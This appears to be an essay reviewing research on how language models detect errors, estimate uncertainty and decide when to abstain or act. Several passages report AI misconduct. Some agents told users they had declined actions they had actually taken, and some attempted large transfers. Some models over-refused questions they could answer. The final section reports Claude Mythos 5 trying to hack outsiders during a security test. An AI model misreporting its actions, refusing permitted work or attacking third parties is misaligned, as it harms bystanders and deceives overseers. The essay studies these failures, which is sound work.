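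Reasoning may also change which errors remain. The reasoning version of Qwen 80B ranked fourth for accuracy in Cacioli's battery, but its score for withdrawing wrong answers was +1.5 points, compared with +29.5 for the less accurate ordinary version. Perhaps the reasoning version had already corrected the errors it could recognise, leaving mostly those it could not. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, by contrast withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, although in four of the areas every answer Cacioli scored was right.

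All the models in these studies predate July 2026, and many are much older. The 64.5% blind spot figure is especially likely to be out of date because it comes from models that did not reason at length before answering.

### Which human routes work in models?

People detect errors by five main routes, and each has some counterpart in models:

| Human route | Counterpart in a model | How well it works |
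|---|---|---|
| The action feels wrong | Comparing an answer with a stored intention | Sometimes for planted text, when someone asks |
| The outcome is unexpected | Comparing a tool's result with the expected one | Poorly in the household tests, where agents never remarked that a shortcut had failed |
| A routine check | Adding "Wait", or rechecking learned in training | Well for planted errors the model knows how to correct |
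| The world blocks the action | An error message from a tool | Only for commands that cannot run |
| Another person steps in | The same model reading the error as a user's, or a second model as critic | Well for many planted errors and omissions, but the same model catches few of its natural errors |

The evidence is strongest for routine checks and outside readers, neither of which requires the model to have flagged a problem first. The weak point is detecting errors through unexpected outcomes, which is how people noticed most of the errors they made while working out something new.

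## What do uncertainty and abstention methods measure?

A model that misses an unexpected result may still be uncertain about the answer it bases on that result. Developers can measure this by computing an uncertainty score for each answer, and have the model abstain when the score is too high. Whether this resembles an expert noticing that something is wrong depends on where the score comes from.

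### Reading the token probabilities

The score that takes the least computation uses the probabilities the model computes anyway. A program multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, so longer answers tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 90%, a five-token answer scores 59% and a 20-token answer only 12%. Researchers usually correct for this by averaging over the tokens. Even then, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out, the score mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about how to word them.

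Raw probabilities also tend to be too extreme. Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct this, divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a constant chosen using questions with known answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that a constant of 4.1 worked best for GPT-4o. It turns a raw split of 98% to 2% between two options into 72% to 28%. Scaling improves calibration but doesn't change discrimination.

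### Asking the model

A developer can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works even when the company hides the model's token probabilities. Recent models differ widely in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in almost all its answers and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was much closer to calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

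The gap can be far larger on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled nine (10%).

Its estimates were still useful for ranking, with a discrimination of 0.71, though that figure is rough because there were only nine successes. It settled three of the eight conjectures it rated at 80% to 89%, and two of the 42 it rated at 50% to 59%. A mathematician could reasonably use the estimates to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to predict how many would be settled.

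Another method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own proposed answer to a question is true, and uses the probability it gives to the token "True" as the score. A variant called P(IK), for "I know", estimates whether the model knows the answer before it gives one. Both date from 2022. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports that P(True) did poorly on a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. On one benchmark, it scored 52 out of 100 for ranking answers, where 50 is chance, compared with 60 for stated confidence and 77 for a method based on repeated answers. All three were close to chance on another benchmark.

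### Agreement among repeated answers

That method is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested on the models of the time. A program asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A second model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, semantic entropy is

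*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

If we ask a model ten times when a bridge opened, seven answers might mean 1937, two 1936 and one 1933, all worded differently. With logarithms to base 2, the semantic entropy is *H* = 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.16 bits. Counting wordings instead of meanings would give ten different answers and an entropy of 3.32 bits, the highest possible for ten samples. If all ten answers meant 1937, the semantic entropy would be zero.

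Repeating the question can reveal uncertainty that token probabilities don't show. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that answered "D" with a token entropy of zero to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits.

The grouping can go wrong, though. In one of Farquhar's examples, some answers gave an exact date and others only the year, so the program treated them as different in meaning and reported uncertainty where there was none.

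How well agreement works depends mainly on the kind of error. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) reports good results on trivia with a refined version of the method, but two other studies focused on errors that a model makes with confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used questions about common misconceptions, and *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers with a token probability of at least 95%.

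| Study | What the model answered | Discrimination of agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | General, medical and mathematical questions | 0.79 |
| Karimi and colleagues | Trivia, with the refined version | 0.88 |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | Questions about common misconceptions | 0.58 |
| *The Alignment Paradox* | Only answers with high token probability | 0.52 and 0.54 |

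Farquhar and colleagues had warned that their method, which they designed to catch arbitrary errors that change from one attempt to the next, does not help when a model has learned something false. In *The Alignment Paradox*, more than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across ten repeats. The spread of probability in the model's final layer did somewhat better on these answers, at 0.69 and 0.73, so token probabilities can indicate some uncertainty even when the samples agree.

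### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction sets a threshold for any of these scores, with a guarantee. A developer might take 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers and record the probability the model gave to the right option each time. Suppose the 90th highest of these probabilities is 15%. On a new question, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 15%. If only one remains, the model gives it as the answer, and if several remain, it abstains or asks for help.

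The right option will be among those kept at least 90% of the time, provided the new question is of the same kind as the others. Its figure is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls below the top 90 only one time in ten. This holds however bad the model is, because a bad model keeps more options.

The guarantee requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is hard to maintain for agents, because each step depends on earlier ones. Ordinary thresholds can also fail when the questions change. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) set a threshold for P(True) on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another. At one of the settings tested, the threshold did worse than telling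 the models they could reply "I abstain".

The 90% is also an average, so a system could meet it by doing very well on routine questions and badly on the rare strange ones, which are the ones an expert would want flagged.

### Does low confidence make a model abstain?

In all these methods, an outside program decides when the model should abstain. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models also use their own confidence when they decide themselves. They gave 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

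In the first phase, the models had to pick one of four options. The researchers recorded the token probabilities and, in a separate step, asked the models to rate their confidence on a ten-point scale. In the second phase, the models could choose a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its confidence in the first phase predicted which ones. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as the question's difficulty or subject matter.

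GPT-4o gave up more right answers than wrong ones when it abstained. Its right answers fell from 63.7% of all questions to 30.0%, while its wrong answers fell from 36.3% to 13.4%. The instructions probably contributed by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

The third phase used activation steering, which adds a pattern to a model's internal activations as it runs, to test whether confidence affects abstention. The pattern was the difference between Gemma's average activations on 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and 25 where it favoured one only weakly. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference could not simply reflect accuracy. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of questions. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

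This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it is less certain that it is purely confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the 50 questions by how strongly Gemma preferred answering to abstaining, so the pattern may partly encode a preference for the "abstain" option itself. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of abstaining, which is close to the outcome they wanted to explain.

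In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models how confident they had to be to answer, and higher thresholds led to more abstention.

In all four models, stated confidence also helped predict abstention, even after controlling for token probabilities. The two measures were only weakly correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4), and both could be partly predicted from Gemma's activations just before it answered. So a model's stated confidence adds information beyond its token probabilities. However, stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The added information helps predict what the model will do, but it may not help find errors.

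### Questions that have no good answer

Every question in that experiment had a right answer, but a model also needs to recognise questions that don't have one. If a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, the model can't answer without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some lack essential information or are unclear about what the user wants. Others have a false premise, depend on opinion, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer.

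The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Results ranged from almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details to near-perfect on one set of questions with no known answer. Larger models in the Llama family were hardly better than small ones.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. Their reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out, and they sometimes invented information missing from the question. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards definite answers too strongly. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

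Later work suggests that the problem comes from how models are trained rather than from reasoning itself. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models failed to abstain even when their internal states indicated that a problem was unsolvable. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models abstained better when training rewarded efficient reasoning.

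Peter Gostev's BullshitBench contains 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, reports that GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large clearly rejected 2% of the questions, GPT-5.4 rejected 48%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the most, at 91%. More reasoning often made no difference or lowered the score. Because all 100 questions are nonsense, a model that objected to everything would get full marks.

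*EarthRecord* (2026) shows why tests should include answerable questions too. It asks agents about changes in land use over four decades of satellite images, and allows "insufficient evidence" as an answer. On questions where that was correct, ten models gave it in at least 30 of 36 runs. But some of the newest models also gave it when the evidence was sufficient, mostly without having looked at an image. On 41 questions that required a map, the results for two models were:

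| Model | Declined | Right when it answered | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.5% | 98.0% | about 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.9% | 75.9% | about 69% |

GPT-6 Astra would look better on a test that counted only wrong answers, but it often declined to answer unnecessarily. It declined the same 25 questions of this general type in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time.

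### Ten answers that agree

Abstention tests measure whether a model declines questions it shouldn't answer. Most uncertainty scores are calculated from the model's answer, so they can be misleading when the question itself is flawed.

Suppose the trainee in the sepsis case asks a model how far to turn up the incubator. She gives it the four falling temperatures and mentions that the heel prick is still bleeding. The model answers ten times, and every answer means "by half a degree". All the answers fall into one group, so *p* = 1 and semantic entropy is −1 × log 1 = 0. The token probabilities and P(True) may well be high, because half a degree could be a sensible answer for a baby who is merely cold. But the premise that he is merely cold is false, and no score that measures doubt about the half degree will show that.

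If one of the ten answers had said that the baby might have an infection, semantic entropy would still be only 0.47 bits, the same as if that answer had said "by one degree". The program would probably treat the answers as reliable and pass on the majority view, although the answer about infection would be more useful than the other nine.

A good current model might mention infection every time, but the scores would not have detected the problem, because ten answers that all mentioned infection would also have an entropy of zero. High entropy can also be misleading. A request for a good cat name will produce ten different answers even though nothing is wrong.

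Real questions show the same weakness. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, took 1,000 questions that people had posted on Reddit, half of which rested on a false premise, and tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how well each score separated the two halves:

| Score | Discrimination |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.49–0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.54–0.58 |
| P(IK) | 0.54–0.66 |
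| Asking directly whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Classifiers trained on internal activations | 0.69–0.78 |

The models were about as confident when answering questions with false premises as when answering sound ones. Wagner did not test semantic entropy, and larger models may do better.

### How the scores compare with what experts do

Experts notice a mismatch because they know what is typical. Token probabilities capture some of this knowledge. When Wagner asked one small model about real and invented countries, low confidence identified the questions about invented ones with a discrimination of 0.90. But an invented name is strange on its own, whereas experts often notice a strange combination of ordinary things. In the house fire, the quiet seemed odd to the captain only because the room was so hot.

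Experts also predict what should happen next and then check whether it does. An uncertainty score for a single answer contains no such prediction. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be the probability the model gives to each token of a tool's output, but that measures how unusual the text is. A list of random file names would get a very low probability, while "no changes" would get a high one even if the agent had just changed something.

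Confidence scores at each step, even if calibrated, do not determine how often an agent completes the whole task. If an agent attempts 100 two-step tasks and gets each step right in 90 of them, a stated confidence of 90% per step is perfectly calibrated. But the agent completes 90 tasks if both steps fail on the same ten, and only 80 if they fail on different ones. Lin and colleagues tested four models over as many as 50 steps and found that the models' confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

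Missing events are even harder for these methods to detect, because the methods score what the model writes, and an event that doesn't happen may leave nothing to score. The closest tests use questions with missing information. For example, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) replaces the correct option with a wrong one and checks whether the model then abstains. The model needs the missing item to answer these questions, so a careful attempt should expose the gap. But a fire commander doesn't need to see the white smoke to keep spraying water, so continuing the task may not reveal that the smoke is missing.

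The nurse distrusted her blood sugar strips, whereas an uncertainty score is normally calculated as if the instrument's reading were correct. If a tool reports a blood sugar of 60, a model may answer ten times out of ten that the level is not critical, but that agreement doesn't show whether the tool works. Testing the tool takes a different kind of measurement, like the nurse's laboratory test. Lin and colleagues argue more generally that errors from tools and the environment arise outside the model, so no measure of the model's own uncertainty can fully account for them.

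Agreement between samples can mislead most when the doubt is about the frame, because the wording of a question can impose the same frame on every sample. Telling a model to question the frame is not enough either. Wagner instructed Llama-3.1-8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. The model objected to 74% of the false premises, up from none, but also to 57% of the sound ones. Qwen2.5-7B objected to sound premises slightly more often than to false ones. As with some of the household agents, the instruction changed the models' criterion for objecting much more than their sensitivity to false premises.

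### What the methods can still contribute

These methods arguably cover part of the gap. Low confidence flags some unfamiliar inputs, and the best models on BullshitBench reject most nonsense without any added score. Internal activations also contain information about false premises that the usual scores miss. When Wagner used a classifier on those activations to choose which questions got the instruction to look for false assumptions, Llama-3.1-8B objected to 42% of the false premises and only 14% of the sound ones. It caught fewer false premises than before, but its objections were much more likely to be justified.

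Many experts cannot provide a calibrated probability. Neither the nurse in the sepsis case nor the fire captain put a number on the danger. A rule for when to raise an alarm can use a probability of 2% directly, but it can't use a nurse's worry until someone has counted how often worried nurses are right.

This advantage depends on the model being calibrated, and in *ConfidenceBench* the human tester was better calibrated than any of the models. That is only one test, and it does not show how well professionals would do in their own field. Overconfidence is easier to correct than poor discrimination. If a model's estimates rank problems well, a developer can compare past estimates with outcomes and adjust the numbers, as long as new problems resemble the old ones.

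Models may need separate scores for doubt about the answer and doubt about the question. Wagner set two limits for Llama-3.1-8B, allowing it to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most half of the questions it would get wrong. Within these limits, a threshold on confidence alone let the model give 5 of the 16 right answers in the test, and adding a second threshold, for whether the question was answerable, raised this to 12. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the unanswerable questions in this test were easy to recognise from their wording.

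## Do language models weigh what an error would cost?

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### How confident is confident enough?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, its expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*)λ

Abstaining scores zero, so the model should answer only when this is positive, which means when

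*c* > λ / (1 + λ)

This is another form of the rule for raising an alarm, because it compares the odds of being right with the ratio of the two costs.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 10 | 90.9% | −1.2 | +0.45 |
| 100 | 99.0% | −19.2 | −4.05 |

When the penalty for errors is high, even slight overconfidence can greatly lower a model's score. With λ = 100, a model that is 99.5% confident should answer. But if only 95% of such answers are right, it loses an average of about 4 points per answer, even though it follows the rule perfectly.

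### Penalties in the prompt

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces RiskEval, a test built around this rule. The researchers told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, let them answer or abstain, and asked how confident they were. The questions came from three sets: school mathematics, graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

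Penalties of up to 100 barely changed how often the models abstained. They still answered almost every question, even where under the rule they should have declined most. Their stated confidence didn't change either, which is appropriate because the penalty for an error doesn't affect whether an answer is true.

The researchers then had a program, instead of the models, decide when to abstain. It applied the rule to each model's stated confidence and withheld the answers whose confidence was too low. The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and always abstaining would score 0.

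| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fitted its own confidence | Score when the model decided | Score when the program decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

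The program recovered between 40% and 99% of the loss across all ten models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models often detect their own uncertainty but fail to act on it.

That describes GPT-5-nano well. It estimated its chance of being right at about half and answered anyway, although it needed at least 91%. The description fits Gemini 2.5 Flash less well, because that model's decisions matched its stated confidence more often than any other model's. It still lost many points because it was confident in wrong answers. On these questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points, so even a perfect decision rule had to rely on inaccurate estimates. All ten models scored below zero even when the program decided whether to answer, and a program that ignored their confidence and withheld every answer would have scored higher.

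One possible objection to RiskEval is that the model has to calculate the confidence threshold itself, which is 91% for a penalty of 10. Wang and colleagues tried telling the model to use its confidence when deciding whether to answer. This changed almost nothing, but the model still had to calculate the threshold.

### Stating the threshold

Ordinary benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a few special tests of uncertainty won't fix this, and that models will keep learning to guess until the main benchmarks stop rewarding lucky guesses.

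Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed a way to do it, which Moon describes. The prompt includes a threshold *t* and a scoring rule. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns *t*, so the model should answer when its chance of being right is above *t*. This is the same rule as before, with λ = *t* / (1 − *t*), so thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 match penalties of 1, 3 and 9. Kalai's team tried this on four frontier models, and all four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at 0.75 and 0.9, they all scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

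Moon tested the same wording on 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). In half the conditions, he added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained.

| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
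| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by about five points. In one version, the decisions on 40% of the questions could not all have followed the rule. For example, a model might decline to answer at one threshold and then answer at a stricter one.

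Abstention was already 93% at the lowest threshold, so it had little room to rise. But that can't be the main explanation, because four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their rates still moved by at most 3.4 points.

The small models might have been unable to estimate how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B did much better, at 0.46, but when it answered real questions without being given a probability, the threshold changed how often it abstained by only three points.

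In signal detection terms, the line offering these models a way out moved their criterion a long way, while the stated consequences of an error hardly moved it. A tester who saw only the 91% might wrongly conclude that the models had become careful about a serious mistake.

### Models that follow a threshold in part

Kumaran and colleagues got a more encouraging result. Their prompt told a model to estimate the probability that its answer was right, without writing it down, and to abstain if that probability was below *T*%. The models abstained more often when *T* was higher, starting with the questions where they had been less confident.

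They did not follow the instruction exactly. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

*T* ≈ 1.8 × confidence − 98

A model that followed the instruction would switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold equal to its confidence. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it switched at about 46%. Even when completely certain, it would have switched at about 82%. Moon points out that it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, which is hard to defend because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Of the four models, only DeepSeek gave about equal weight to its own confidence and the instructed threshold.

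The prompt's wording mattered here too. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. So Gemma can follow a threshold, but a developer who wrote one sensible prompt could easily have concluded otherwise.

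I don't think these studies contradict each other as much as their titles suggest. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as following a threshold. Kumaran's team found that abstention rises with the threshold and depends on confidence. To score well on RiskEval or under the scoring rule from Kalai's team, a model must also abstain the right amount and have reliable confidence. The four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still scored worse than if they had never answered.

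The models differ as well. Moon compared his four finished models with those frontier models on the same benchmark. The frontier models abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75, but none of his did. The tasks also differ in how much they leave to the model. Kumaran's prompt gave the threshold, described the comparison and listed abstention as option 5, while RiskEval gave only the penalty for a mistake. Moon also cites work from 2025 in which frontier models made better choices about penalties when the decision was split into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value.

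The ten RiskEval models all date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4o is older still. Models from late 2026 may well do the arithmetic without help, but I am more doubtful that their confidence would be good enough for a penalty of 100.

### Training models to take the cost into account

If prompts work poorly, developers could train the behaviour instead. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to do this with Qwen3-14B. The first used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and penalise wrong ones according to the threshold in the prompt. The second left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector, built from the same model, to judge whether each answer was correct. The system showed an answer only if the selector's calibrated probability that it was correct was above the threshold.

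They tested both at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in the reinforcement learning. A positive score is better than the score for always abstaining. The first three columns of results are for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and the last is for NQ-Open, another set of factual questions.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Score | Score on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
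| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best version from reinforcement learning | 28% | 22% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Original model's calibrated P(True) | 20% | 23% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 31% | 15% | +0.042 | −0.012 |

The selector answered more trivia questions than the P(True) filter and got fewer of them wrong. A partial human review of the grading left that result almost unchanged. On NQ-Open, the selector again beat the filter on average but still scored below zero. The researchers had calibrated it on trivia, and its probabilities did not transfer well enough to NQ-Open.

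Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious than the original, but it did not clearly teach the model to respond to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by about two percentage points, whether or not the training reward had depended on the threshold.

Terven and colleagues identify one reason it is hard for models to learn to weigh the consequences of an error. Training compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the others. Under their scoring, a correct answer gets 1 − *t* and a wrong one gets −*t*, where *t* is the threshold. The scores are 0.4 and −0.6 at a threshold of 0.6, and 0.1 and −0.9 at 0.9, but the difference is always 1. If every attempt is an answer, the comparison is therefore the same at any threshold, and the model learns nothing about how heavily errors are penalized.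 It can learn this only when some of its attempts are abstentions.

Moon ran into a different problem when he trained OLMo 3 7B on examples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. With training at four thresholds, it answered more questions at lower thresholds, as it should. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made either version answer more than 90% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, so a small change in the prompt could override whatever the model had learned about the consequences of errors.

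Training could still work. The same method did better on Qwen2.5-7B, and Moon cites a study in which models each trained for one fixed penalty outperformed an external threshold when penalties were high. That might be enough for a hospital where the penalty for an error is always roughly the same, but a general assistant faces a different penalty λ with every request.

### When nobody states the penalty

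Experts infer from the situation how serious an error would be, for instance from how much time is left and whether the next step is irreversible. Nobody gave the nurse in the sepsis case a numerical penalty for missing an infection. Agents also need to make this judgment from the situation. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a user can read a chatbot's wrong answer and discard it, but an agent's wrong action has already changed something and may limit how anyone can correct it.

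*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair were identical except that one had a detail that made it wrong to go ahead, such as missing information or a failed tool. A model passed only if it completed one task and held back on the other, so a model that always acted or always refused would score zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at just over 59%. GPT-5.5 scored 52.5%.

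In about half of the pairs, the agent was asked to change something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. In the rest, it was asked only for a report. If agents weighed the consequences of errors, they should have been more careful when a task would change something. But they held back correctly on 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of the report-only tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that models don't treat a change of state as a reason for restraint.

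I find this suggestive but not conclusive. The two halves contained different tasks, and the reasons to stop may have been harder to spot in one of them. The grading was also stricter for tasks that involved a change, because an agent had to refuse in words and leave the action undone. Whether a task changes something is also a crude measure of how severe an error would be. A false report about a drug could do far more harm than saving a draft, even though only saving the draft changes anything.

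Two of the eight categories dealt more directly with serious consequences. The table shows how often agents held back when they should have, counting only pairs where they completed the harmless version.

| Model | Danger evident before starting | Danger discovered while working |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10% | 62% |

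For 16 of the 17 models, the second figure was higher. Perhaps agents treat a dangerous request as permission because the user asked for it, but treat a warning from a tool as new information. Each category had fewer than 40 pairs and each agent tried each task once, so the individual figures are rough.

Some failures came mostly from doing things in the wrong order. Seven models that were asked to cancel and rebook a flight cancelled it before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 115 runs, about 2.6% of those where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then told the user it had declined. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

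### The same act with and without an undo

A better test keeps the task fixed and changes only whether the user can reverse the action. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test as part of a larger experiment in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. In a typical task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations match that name and nothing in the request distinguishes them.

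An agent that guesses which one to cancel has a 50% chance of being right. Under the penalty rule, if a wrong cancellation is easy to reverse and does half as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%, and the agent may as well go ahead. If the cancellation is final and a wrong one does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 91% and the agent should ask. Asking takes little effort, so a good agent would often ask anyway, but it has much more reason to when the cancellation is final.

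Zhao and colleagues gave 13 agents an undo tool and told them that the action was reversible. Agents that had held back then acted more often, four of them by 21 to 44 percentage points in one version of the task. This is the clearest sign in these studies that agents adjust to how bad a mistake would be when nobody has expressed that as a number.

However, an undo tool can fix a wrong cancellation only if the user learns that there may be something to undo, and the agents often didn't tell them. In the condition where the search results showed a second matching reservation, 12 agents went ahead with the cancellation in some runs. Of those 12, 11 mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs where they acted.

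Some agents were also less careful when they needed to be more careful. With both matching records in view, Qwen3 Coder Next acted on one of them in 18% of runs when the action was something like a cancellation. It went ahead in 98% of runs when the action was to send the record's details to a third party, which is among the hardest actions for an agent to undo. I suspect the model had learned to treat "delete" and "cancel" as dangerous and "send" as ordinary, but the experiment doesn't show this.

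A prompt line limiting agents to what the user had explicitly authorised had a large effect, as Moon's line did. Across 36 agents, 54% of runs without the line ended with the agent acting on one reservation despite being told of two, compared with 9% of runs with it. Only seven agents applied the line selectively. Sixteen became reluctant to act even when a single record matched and nothing was in doubt.

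The newest models in the study did far better. When the search reported two reservations but showed only one, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always looked up the other one and never cancelled either. When only one reservation existed, they acted in at least 96% of runs, so their caution was not just a general reluctance to act. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that it had waited because there were two reservations and "cancelling can't be undone".

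That sounds like an expert's reasoning about an irreversible step, but Zhao and colleagues did not give these three models the reversible version, so the result isn't proof. A model that always asks when two records match would behave the same way, and could add the remark about undoing after it had decided to ask. The models' caution also depended on a fairly visible warning. When a note beside the search result said that other reservations might match, they acted in 3% to 14% of runs. When the same information appeared only in the search tool's description, they acted in 38% to 81%, although a wrong cancellation would have harmed the user just as much.

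### Calling an action harmful and taking it anyway

The most serious case so far is the attack by Claude Mythos 5 during AISI's security test in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the agents took 19 actions to try to hack outsiders, including trying to slip malicious code into a public software project and creating fake identities.

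When AISI replayed the scenario for an analysis published in October, the model often attacked, even though it said attacking would do harm when asked separately. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

The model's habit of assuming that everything was part of a test partly explains this. Axios reports that in August AISI was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. But under the penalty rule, that assumption excuses little. Suppose that attacking a real person does 100 times as much harm as finishing the exercise does good. The model should then go ahead only if it is more than 99% sure that the person is not real. Its grounds for thinking so were invalid, and it had a plain statement to the contrary. It may have disbelieved the statement, since a test could easily include one, but it would have needed to be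 almost certain that the statement was false to justify the attack.

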